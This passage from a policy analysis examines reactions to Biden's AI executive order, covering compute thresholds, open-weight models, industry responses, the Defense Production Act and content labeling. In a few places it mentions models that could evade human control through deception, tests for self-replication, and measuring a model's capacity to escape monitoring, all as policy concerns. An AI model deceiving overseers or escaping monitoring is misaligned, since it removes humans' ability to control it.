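| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |

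The estimates assume six operations per parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they include only those parameters. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, owned the model that came closest to the threshold while the order was in force.

### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

People worried about AI safety often describe models as "black boxes", because even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it reaches an answer. The letter damaged its credibility by claiming that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in written evidence to the British Parliament.

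The letter's claim was false. The month before, Anthropic had published a widely admired result in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers had broken down the activity of a toy language model with one layer and 512 neurons into several thousand features that people could mostly understand. Commercial models had dozens of layers and many thousands of times more neurons. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Casado admitted the claim was wrong.

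The error matters because the claim supported the argument against oversight. If anyone could tell from a model's weights how it would behave, a government would have less need for red-team tests, and users could inspect an open model before trusting it. But a person who downloads a model gets billions of numbers and no explanation of them. Open weights let independent researchers study those numbers, which is a good argument for openness. The signatories could have made that argument without pretending that the work of explaining the numbers was finished.

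### "Good news" for openness

Three researchers who favored open models read the order very differently from Andreessen Horowitz: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, and Rishi Bommasani, who studied foundation models at Stanford. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they sorted policies that might affect open models into six groups and looked for each in the order. They found provisions from every group except the one they feared most.

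Narayanan and colleagues thought that serious liability for what others do with a model would amount to a ban on releasing weights, because a developer cannot supervise people who run a copy on their own computers. They also objected to licensing because, as the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls, a government would need ever more "draconian global surveillance" to stop unlicensed developers. Graham had the same worry about private computing, but Narayanan and colleagues were objecting to licensing, which the order did not contain.

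They did not consider the reporting duty "a deal breaker", since every open model released by then was far below the threshold. But they doubted that any criterion fixed in advance could predict how risky an individual model would be. They also pointed out that once a developer has released a model, other people can fine-tune it cheaply and change its behavior a great deal without having to report anything. They expected a second tier of models to appear just under the threshold if the reports proved burdensome. Still, they thought the reports could give the government a better picture of the risks overall.

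They most liked an approach they called defending attack surfaces, in which the government would protect the things criminals might attack rather than try to keep capable AI away from criminals, which they did not think would work. They found this approach throughout the order, in the screening of synthetic DNA, the use of AI to find and fix software flaws, and methods for proving that a government document is authentic. On authenticity, they worried more that people would stop trusting anything real than that people would believe fakes.

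Better DNA screening avoids the dispute over applications and models because it helps whether the danger comes from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Mowshowitz agreed that such defenses were a great idea but did not see how they could be enough if many people had unrestricted access to the most advanced models. Neither side had evidence on how far defenses could keep up with the threats.

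They were disappointed that the order did not make developers disclose their training data, the labor behind it or how people used their models. They welcomed the instructions to promote competition and the pilot program to give academics computing power, but thought the pilot fell far short of a real commitment to open AI. They would have preferred a publicly funded effort, closer to CERN, the European physics laboratory, to build open models that could compete with the best commercial ones.

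Their reading is more persuasive than the letter because they tied each judgment to a provision. It also depended on what agencies did next, and the report under section 4.6 mattered most for open models.

### The Commerce Department's conclusions

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked for comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. It published its report on 30 July, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

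The NTIA recommended no restrictions on open weights for now. It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. The agency assessed marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It advised the government to collect evidence, decide which signs of danger would call for action, and keep the ability to act, possibly by limiting access to the weights of some future model.

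Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, told reporters that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report took "a more balanced view", according to Fortune (2024). His remarks suggest that opinion inside the administration had shifted. The letter and the many comments in favor of openness may have contributed, but the outcome was also consistent with the neutral wording of section 4.6. The order's only direct examination of open models produced a result close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted, at least for the moment.

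The dispute over open models continued after the Trump administration repealed the order six months later. In July 2026, as Masnick (2026) recounts on the website Techdirt, the same administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, amid alarm about Chinese ones. Nvidia organized an industry letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed within days of its publication, after their absence had drawn attention, but Anthropic did not.

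### Advanced models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic provided the best evidence so far on the threshold. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to agree on limits tied partly to a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure counts all stages of training.

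Within three years, the threshold had become a badly outdated measure of danger. If the order had survived with its threshold unchanged, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 Claude models, even though they were far more capable than GPT-4, whose successors the threshold was meant to cover.

Kaplan's explanation was algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. For example, DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less computing than Falcon 180B, released 15 months earlier, but scored about 87% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with about 70% for Falcon.

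How developers divide training between stages also matters. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. The comparison between the two companies is rough because they measured pretraining on different data.

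These findings support the doubts of Narayanan and colleagues about judging individual models by computation. They more directly support Mowshowitz, who had warned that the threshold might need to be lowered. They give less support to the argument that governments should regulate only applications, because a model that becomes dangerous with less computation is still dangerous and is harder to find.

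Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer using the same methods generally gets a better model from a bigger run. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. A threshold can therefore still identify the companies most likely to build the strongest models at a given time, if someone keeps adjusting it.

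The adjustment is difficult because companies keep their training methods secret. Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high, so officials relying on them would have set the threshold in the wrong place. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic now favors judging models by their final abilities, their capacity to escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do themselves. Under this approach, independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures are much closer to what a regulator wants to know than a count of operations, but they are more expensive to check and can be checked only after a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance.

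### Small firms and a lower line

Ng expected the threshold to cover too many developers as computing got cheaper. By the end of 2026, its main defect was that it covered too few of the most advanced models. Outside estimates placed only very large companies' models above the threshold. Epoch's estimates, for example, put xAI's Grok 3 above it in February 2025, when xAI had already raised about $12 billion.

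But lowering the threshold, the obvious fix, revives Ng's concern. In October 2026 David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, attacked a draft safety bill that set the threshold at 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November, arguing that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) added that the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

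Kaplan's article, which appeared four days after Sacks's remarks, weakens that comparison. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, they were within a factor of ten of the proposed line, and some were presumably much closer. But Sacks has a point about who else would be covered, because a run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $14 million even at 2023 prices, which many start-ups could afford.

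California tried to avoid the problem in SB 53, which shares the order's computing threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. A revenue test answers the complaint about compliance staff far better than a computing threshold can, because revenue directly measures whether a company can afford lawyers.

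California's SB 53 is based on the assumption that small companies will not build the most dangerous models. The legislators knew this might change. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation. In November 2026 state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators adopt that recommendation, small developers will face rules because of what their models might do, regardless of how little computing they used.

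## Support and opposition among large developers and trade groups

In 2023 only a handful of companies could afford to train a model above the order's computing threshold, and the best-known of them appear not to have publicly objected to the reporting requirement in the week of the signing. Most praised the order in general terms or promised to cooperate. The complaints came from trade associations and free-market groups, and some of the same companies belonged to those associations.

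### What the developers said

The companies differed in how far they committed themselves:

| Company | Who spoke | View of the order | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its president | "another critical step forward" | To work with US officials |
| Google | Its chief legal officer | Still "reviewing" it | To engage constructively with agencies |
| Amazon | A spokesperson | None given | To help customers carry the order out |
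| Adobe | Its general counsel | "great to see" | Nothing specific |
| IBM | Its chief executive | Sends "a critical message" about government AI | Continued support for the voluntary commitments |
| OpenAI | A spokesperson | Thanked Biden and Harris | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic | A co-founder, on X | Emphasis on testing "seems good" | Nothing specific |
| Meta | Nobody | None given | Nothing |

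The statements from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* all mention work for the government. Microsoft's Brad Smith said AI would lower federal costs, and Google's Kent Walker said it would make public services "better, faster, and more secure". Walker was also confident that Google's existing practices would align with the order's principles, but this did not commit the company to anything new. Amazon, which sells implementation support, promised through a spokesperson to support customers "as they work to implement the executive order". IBM's Arvind Krishna, quoted in BigDATAwire (2023), welcomed the order as a sign that the government would use AI responsibly and said IBM supported the voluntary commitments.

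OpenAI was among the companies most likely to have to report, but its spokesperson did not mention the reports. In an emailed statement quoted in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong* (Jones, 2023), the company said it was "grateful" for the administration's work on bringing AI's benefits to government and the public. Anthropic does not appear to have issued a company statement that week. Its co-founder Jack Clark came closest to endorsing the safety provisions, writing that "you can't manage what you can't measure" (The Washington Times, 2023).

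Meta appears to have said nothing about the order. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, speaking in London before the British summit, compared fears about AI to earlier panics over video games, radio and the bicycle. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to*, reported that he also warned against premature calls for regulation. These remarks suggest that Meta had little enthusiasm for new rules, but Clegg was speaking about AI policy in general.

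Companies that did not build the largest models often responded more warmly. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, called the order "the gold standard" for regulating AI on the White House page of endorsements. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, and a group of security companies also praised the order on that page. GDIT, a federal technology contractor, called it "a great start" in a statement to MeriTalk. None of these companies was likely to have to report a model under the order, and several could expect it to bring them customers.

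### The provisions business welcomed

The order's provisions on skilled immigration had the widest support. Section 5.1 gave the State Department and DHS 90 days to speed up visas for people coming to work on AI or study it, and told DHS to make immigration routes for experts easier to use. The Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group whose members include Adobe, Apple and Google, both welcomed these changes. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group that opposed the order, counted them among the order's "well-intended aspects". Employers wanted more AI specialists, and faster visas imposed no duties on employers. Congress sets the annual limit of 85,000 new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled workers, so Biden could not raise it.

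The Chamber also welcomed faster work on technical standards. Companies usually help write these voluntary standards, which are far less threatening than regulations. But NIST was short of staff for the work. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Roll Call (*Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI or*, 2023) that the agency would have to double its team of AI experts to 40. It also did not yet have the roughly $10 million it needed to set up the AI Safety Institute that Harris had announced in Britain. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told Axios that reliable methods for red-teaming and for detecting AI-generated content still required research. Until NIST and others developed those methods, companies could not know what future standards would require.

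SIIA and TechNet, an association of technology companies, welcomed the order's pilot program for shared research computing. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said it would lower the barrier to entry for AI research. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had their own reasons to like the program, because the resources they contributed when it opened in January 2024 introduced researchers to their products.

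Federal purchasing mattered most directly to companies that sell AI. The order discouraged broad bans on generative AI in agencies and called for quicker, cheaper ways to buy it, but vendors risked having the government attach conditions to its purchases. In August 2023, civil-rights groups asked Biden to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on contractors. The same month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that mandating the Blueprint would undermine American competitiveness. The Chamber also requested records on the Blueprint from the White House science office and the agency that manages federal purchasing. The order gave the Chamber much of what it wanted, since the new safeguards bound agencies first and would reach vendors only later, through contracts.

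### "Red tape" and short deadlines

NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* is the harshest statement from a technology trade group. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" and said that officials could shut down any investment in AI, a power the order did not give them. Szabo also argued that the government should apply existing rules to AI before adding new ones. That principle is reasonable, but section 7 of the order largely followed it, for example by having HUD explain how the Fair Housing Act applied to tenant-screening software.

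Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the administration would turn voluntary guidelines into "a back-door regulatory regime for AI". Section 4.3 of the order supports his concern, because it required DHS to build NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and then required officials to take steps to make at least parts of those guidelines mandatory. DHS published guidelines in April 2024, but agencies had not made them mandatory when Trump revoked the order.

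The government counts schools as critical infrastructure, and SIIA also feared that a process led by DHS could hold back useful classroom software. It wanted the Department of Education to take part, and Section 8 partly met this request by giving the education secretary a year to develop guidance on AI. SIIA said it supported the order overall, but it thought the duties on companies building large models were "not well calibrated" to the risks and did not say what a better calibration would be.

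James Czerniawski compared the order with Europe's "abysmal tech policy strategy" in Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023). The comparison is loose because the European Union was then negotiating a law that would impose binding requirements and large fines on private companies, while most of Biden's instructions were to federal agencies.

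The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the order a step toward the risk-based framework it wanted, but thought that short, overlapping deadlines would produce "ill-informed rulemaking". Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at the Chamber, told Roll Call that agencies might issue as many as 90 requests for comment, so interested groups could miss some. The concern was fair, since OMB allowed about five weeks for comments on its draft guidance and Commerce allowed 30 days on its reporting rule. The Chamber was probably large enough to keep up, but a small company or a local civil-rights group would have had more trouble.

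In FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*, Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center said he expected agencies to miss deadlines. The White House reported that agencies completed more than 100 actions in the first year, which suggests that the schedule was workable for the government, though that count doesn't measure how carefully officials read the comments.

### The Defense Production Act

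The most serious legal complaint was that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to justify requiring reports on large models. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), an anti-tax advocacy group, raised it within four days of the signing. On 14 November, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation requested government documents on the decision to use the Act (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI*, 2023). Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the commerce secretary in February 2024 to argue that the Act let the government promote production but not regulate a new technology.

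Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and Title III lets him expand production through loans and subsidies. Biden instead based section 4.2 of the executive order on a provision in Title VII that lets the president demand information from "any person" when he needs it to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense.

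Some objections conflict with the text of the Defense Production Act. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024) that there was no national emergency on AI, but the Act's stated purpose includes meeting defense needs in peacetime. Americans for Prosperity's foundation complained that the reporting duty seemed to cover developers with no government contract, but the Act's wording, "any person," includes those developers.

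Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, made a better case to a House subcommittee in March 2024. The transcript, House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), records his three reasons:

- The Act addresses threats to industry's ability to supply what the country's defense needs, and the United States already led the world in supplying AI.
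- Even if there were a shortage, the reports would not produce any more AI.
- The Act does not let a president skip the legislative process, and Congress was considering 28 bills on AI.

The first two reasons would be very strong against a subsidy or an order to build something, but they are weaker against a request for information, because the government may need to study an industry to find out whether it has a weakness. Commerce had used the power for compulsory industry surveys for decades. Trump also used it. His 2025 order on minerals gave the head of a federal finance agency the authority to assess the industrial base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production*.

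Still, a minerals survey covers what companies can produce, while Section 4.2 also required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That looks more like supervision than an industry study. Commerce later argued that military suppliers would need reliable and secure AI, which fits the questions about protecting model weights much better than those about biological weapons.

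Democrats at the hearing defended Biden mostly by saying that Congress had not acted. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings said he had invoked the Act because there was no legislation, and Representative Gerald Connolly said a president had to act on urgent matters when Congress would not. Congress's inaction explains Biden's motive but gave him no legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, even though he thought a strike would endanger troops. By the same logic, Chilson's 28 bills did not take away any power Congress had already granted, because none had become law.

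The longest critique was *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a January 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, argued that presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and foreseeable emergencies, such as the need for vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. She also cited a case about a different statute, in which a federal appeals court required an order to have a clear connection, or "nexus", to the purposes of the law behind it.

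Mehra's argument is weaker where she describes Biden's purposes. She wrote that the reporting duty rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but she took most of those concerns from the order's introduction. The definition that triggers the reports refers to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Congress has also expanded what counts as national defense under the Act, as Nicastro (2024), a Congressional Research Service analyst, told a House committee. Mehra herself wrote that since the years after the September 11 attacks, the term has included protecting critical infrastructure, which can consist of computer systems.

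Mehra also thought courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and Section 4.2 already required something similar. The Act therefore probably allowed Commerce to survey which developers were building large models and how they protected them, but a permanent requirement to report dangerous abilities was more open to challenge. No court ruled on the question, and Charles Blanchard had not expected the companies to sue.

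Some witnesses and members of Congress described Biden's order as stricter than it was. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, but the order only required them to report their own tests. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, said that companies would share their secrets daily, but Commerce later proposed quarterly reports.

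Mace's practical worry, that the information the government collected could be stolen, was better founded. She noted that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email in 2023, and cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the government would be compiling a "target list" for foreign spies. A file showing where the largest computing clusters were and how companies guarded their models would be valuable to a thief, so Commerce has reason to collect less and protect it well, regardless of what the Act allows.

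### The major questions doctrine

The Chamber wanted agencies to respect the major questions doctrine, under which federal courts require clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. A vague phrase in an old statute is not enough. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had exceeded its authority in regulating power plants' greenhouse-gas emissions.

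Mehra suggested that courts might apply the doctrine to section 4.2. She acknowledged having no dollar figures but thought compliance and delayed products could be very expensive. Commerce's low estimate of the paperwork does not support this, and its proposed rule did not delay any release. Mehra's case for political significance is stronger, since state legislators introduced 694 bills on AI in 2024. But she noted that courts are more lenient when Congress delegates power over matters such as foreign affairs, where the president has his own constitutional authority.

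The doctrine was a bigger obstacle for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Crenshaw cited the commission's plan for rules on commercial surveillance and data security, which could have applied to companies across the economy. He thought such broad rules might be unlawful without new authority from Congress. He also thought the FTC and the financial regulators might use Biden's order "as a justification to continue how they have operated".

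### Competition and the FTC

Section 5.3 directed agencies to promote competition in AI, including by addressing "concentrated control of key inputs" such as chips and data, and by stopping dominant companies from disadvantaging their rivals. It encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking. The trade group SIIA called this a "directive to the FTC" and said it would undermine American leadership. But the order could only encourage the FTC to act, because the FTC is an independent regulator. The commission gained no new powers and could have ignored the section.

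Critics of big technology companies thought the greater danger was that the FTC would do too little. In the Open Markets Institute's *Statement on the Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly group, called the order "enormously important" because it showed how much authority the government already had. He wanted officials to enforce laws that require "monopoly gatekeeper corporations" to treat everyone who depends on them the same. Lynn and NetChoice both thought existing law covered much of the problem, but NetChoice used this to argue against further rules, while Lynn wanted regulators to use the law more aggressively against companies such as NetChoice's members.

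Maria Langholz of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, told Common Dreams that technology giants were already sweeping up small innovators and would keep doing so "in the absence of a major intervention". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was glad that Biden had included competition but warned against letting industry lead the discussion.

Langholz's prediction held up well. During 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, one of the seven companies that had signed the first voluntary commitments. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept, and Google with Character.AI. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It published a staff report a year later but did not try to break up any of them. The commission used its own statutory powers, so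 it might well have acted without Biden's encouragement.

A court also agreed with the Chamber's legal doubts in one important case. In August 2024, in a lawsuit the Chamber had joined, a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. The judge held that the commission lacked the authority to issue the ban. The ruling concerned the same kind of power over competition that section 5.3 had encouraged the FTC to consider using.

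But business groups did not always object when a president gave the FTC work to do. In 2025 NetChoice praised an order in which Trump told the commission and the Justice Department to look for regulations that stifled competition. That December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump's order against state AI laws, though it also asked Congress for a permanent framework. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) explains that the order requires the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on how consumer-protection law applies to AI models. The groups' support for these orders suggests that in 2023 they worried less about presidential influence over the FTC than about more regulation.

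### Companies on both sides

Axios noted that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged both to NetChoice and to industry groups that had welcomed the order. Google's position was especially unclear. The company itself was reviewing the order, while NetChoice called it dangerous and SIIA, another of its trade groups, was pleased with much of it.

The overlap shows that these companies were willing to support organizations with opposing messages. This could be useful to them, since a company that sells to the government can stay on good terms with the White House while a trade group argues for weaker rules. Romanoff was not surprised by the pushback, since trade groups often say that regulation will impede innovation. Axios noted that the industry's lobbying was a major reason technology bills repeatedly failed in Congress.

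But shared membership can't show that Google, Amazon or Meta wrote, approved or agreed with Szabo's statement. Companies join associations for many reasons. Google and Meta had good reason to support NetChoice whatever its position on AI, because it was then challenging Florida and Texas social media laws before the Supreme Court. Szabo issued his statement on the day of the signing, so he had little time to consult members on a text of more than 100 pages.

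The companies' later comments on draft rules, private lobbying and any lawsuits would be better evidence of their views. Axios expected those views to become clearer as agencies carried out the order. Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule, so the large developers never had to decide whether to fight a permanent version.

### Content labeling

Section 4.5 divided respondents more clearly than any other provision. It covered ways to show where a picture, video or text came from and whether AI had made it. Commerce had 240 days to report on the available methods and another 180 to develop guidance. OMB then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the material they publish. The section did not require private companies or individuals to label anything.

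There are three main methods, and they fail in different ways:

- **Provenance records** attach a signed history to a file, showing what device or program made it and how someone edited it. A screenshot usually loses the record.
- **Watermarks** hide a pattern in the content itself. The developer of the AI system has to add the pattern, and a determined user may be able to remove it.
- **Detectors** estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. They need no cooperation from the developer, but they make mistakes.

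Adobe and Digimarc supported the order's section on content authentication, and both had products to promote. Adobe had started an industry initiative on provenance records in 2019 and, according to Axios, championed content authentication in the order. It also wanted Congress to protect artists by passing a law against impersonation. Riley McCormack, chief executive of Digimarc, which sells watermarking technology, was encouraged by the administration's "clear direction regarding the role watermarking must play". SIIA supported further work on provenance too. Julie Owono, who runs the digital-rights group Internet Sans Frontières and sat on Meta's Oversight Board, had no such product. She told Just Security she hoped the order would push companies and governments to solve a problem the industry had struggled with.

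The ACLU warned that investment in watermarking and provenance could affect "the right to speak anonymously". If a witness films a police officer beating a man and posts the video anonymously, a provenance record that identifies the phone or its owner could lead the police to the witness. If the witness deletes the record, viewers and social-media companies might treat the video as a probable fake. The main industry standard allows records that leave out a person's identity, but that does not help if people come to distrust anything without a full record. The ACLU's concern was about how the technology might develop, since section 4.5 of the order put no duty on the witness.

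Justin Hendrix, who edits the website Tech Policy Press, thought the order was too optimistic about the technology. In the same Just Security collection, he wrote that watermarks and detectors "are never going to be reliable solutions at scale". Arithmetic supports him on detectors. Suppose people upload a million pictures to a website, AI made 1% of them, and a detector is right 99% of the time about both real and artificial pictures. It will correctly flag 9,900 of the 10,000 artificial pictures, but it will also flag 9,900 of the 990,000 real ones, so half of the pictures it flags will be real.

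The objections matter much less for the government's own material. If the White House signs its videos, viewers can check whether a supposed speech by the president is authentic without anyone having to catch every fake. Agencies also don't need to speak anonymously. Narayanan and colleagues had specifically praised this use of authentication, and it was the only labeling that section 4.5 was designed to put into practice directly. But the section's three deadlines added up to 600 days, so OMB's instructions were not due until June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

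## The dispute over priorities and over who influenced the order

Some critics objected more to the order's overall emphasis than to any one provision. Several thought it paid too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes and too little to harms AI was already causing. Critics also asked how fears of catastrophe had reached the White House, and they pointed to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had helped draft the order and had received millions of dollars from a donor concerned about such risks.

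### Present harms and future dangers

Paul Barrett of New York University liked much of the order. He wrote in Just Security that it showed the government was determined not to repeat its mistake with social media, whose harms officials had largely ignored while the companies grew. But he worried that an order covering "virtually every AI-related risk imaginable" would fail to put present dangers ahead of speculation about human survival. He wanted officials to start with deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud. He thought this was also the best way to prepare for an existential threat, because the government could build on its rules for today's systems.

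In a statement on the AI Now Institute's website, Sarah Myers West made a similar argument, but to praise the order. She said its attention to labor, civil rights and privacy confirmed that nobody could "deal with the future risks of AI" without dealing properly with the present ones.

Some of the work of regulating today's AI systems also helps agencies prepare for larger models. An agency that has learned to test its benefits software will have staff who can read a test report on a larger model. But a bias audit cannot show whether a model would help someone make a virus, so rules for today's systems can only be part of the preparation.

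Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to the word "safety". Harris had said in Britain on 1 November that governments must address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) accepted that this framing was smart politics but feared that it would turn complaints about surveillance and workers' loss of power into requests for more audits and reports. He compared it with the way President Truman's administration had promoted racial equality partly as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, Chen argued that reformers had ended up improving police procedure while the prison system grew.

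OMB's safeguards partly fit Chen's description, since they consisted largely of tests, assessments and monitoring. But agencies also had to stop using systems that didn't meet the safeguards, which goes beyond paperwork. Events in 2025 support him somewhat better, because Trump's OMB merged the separate categories of rights and safety into one and dropped the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Still, an administration that opposed equity programs would probably have dropped that duty whatever the categories were called.

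Mowshowitz, by contrast, regretted that the order's statement of purpose "unfortunately does not mention existential risk, only threats to national security". The phrase "existential risk" appears nowhere else in the order. But the order does address two of the scenarios that people worried about existential risk have in mind. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control through deception, and it required companies to report any tests for self-replication. The omission therefore made little practical difference, and Mowshowitz thought that anyone with those worries should be happier with the order than without it.

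### What the text gave each side

Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press noted that the order assigned work to nearly every federal agency, but called it "primarily a national security order". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, interviewed in Schneider's *AI Executive Order*, pointed out that most of the order's eight guiding principles concerned "rights, privacy, civil liberties, and safety". His count can't show whether security was the main priority, because it groups safety with rights. The principles also include little about who had to do what.

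A comparison of the instructions in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is more useful:

| Kind of instruction | Discrimination and other present harms | Frontier models and national security |
|---|---|---|
| New duties on private companies | None | Reports on large models and computing clusters |
| Rules for agencies to propose or consider | Two financial regulators "encouraged to consider" requiring bias checks | A rule on cloud companies' foreign customers, and steps to make infrastructure safety guidelines mandatory |
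| Conditions on federal money | A method, to be developed later, of bringing AI contracts into line with OMB's guidance | Research grantees had to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders |
| Duties on agencies | Minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety | A security review of federal data that could help someone make weapons |
| Studies | A report on AI in criminal justice | A report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and a National Academies study of biosecurity |

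Hendrix was right about companies, since nearly all the pressure on them came from the security provisions. But the strictest rules for government agencies' everyday use of AI were about rights, so he was less right about the government.

The order put no new duties on landlords and employers, but this is weak evidence that Biden cared less about discrimination than about dangerous models, because the law already barred landlords and employers from discriminating. No law stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and Section 4.2 began to fill that gap only with a duty to report.

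The deadlines support Hendrix's reading. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in the order and found that 90% of those in the safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% each for workers and privacy. This could have mattered because the Stanford researchers had found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies verifiably carried out more of the tasks with deadlines than of those without. But the largest group of requirements by subject, 21 of the 150, was about hiring AI specialists into government, which fits neither side's account.

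Workers had the best case for saying that the order had neglected them. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, made that case in *Seven Reactions to Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by Newman, Dubal and colleagues. She wrote that the share of large US companies using digital tools to monitor employees had risen from roughly 30% before the pandemic to about 60% two years later. Yet the order did not propose or call for specific regulations for the workplace, though it did for national security. She thought some kinds of monitoring should be banned outright. Biden could not have banned them alone, but he could have told the Labor Department to look for a rule it could write under existing law. The order instead asked for principles, best practices and a reminder that employers must pay people for all the hours they work.

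In the same collection, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted the order to give the National Labor Relations Board a role in enforcing collective bargaining over AI. The board is an independent regulator, so Biden could only have encouraged it to take on that role.

The distraction Barrett feared does not seem to have happened inside the agencies. OMB and HUD issued their civil-rights guidance on time or nearly so, and Commerce's permanent reporting rule was the more noticeable piece of unfinished work.

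### The donor network

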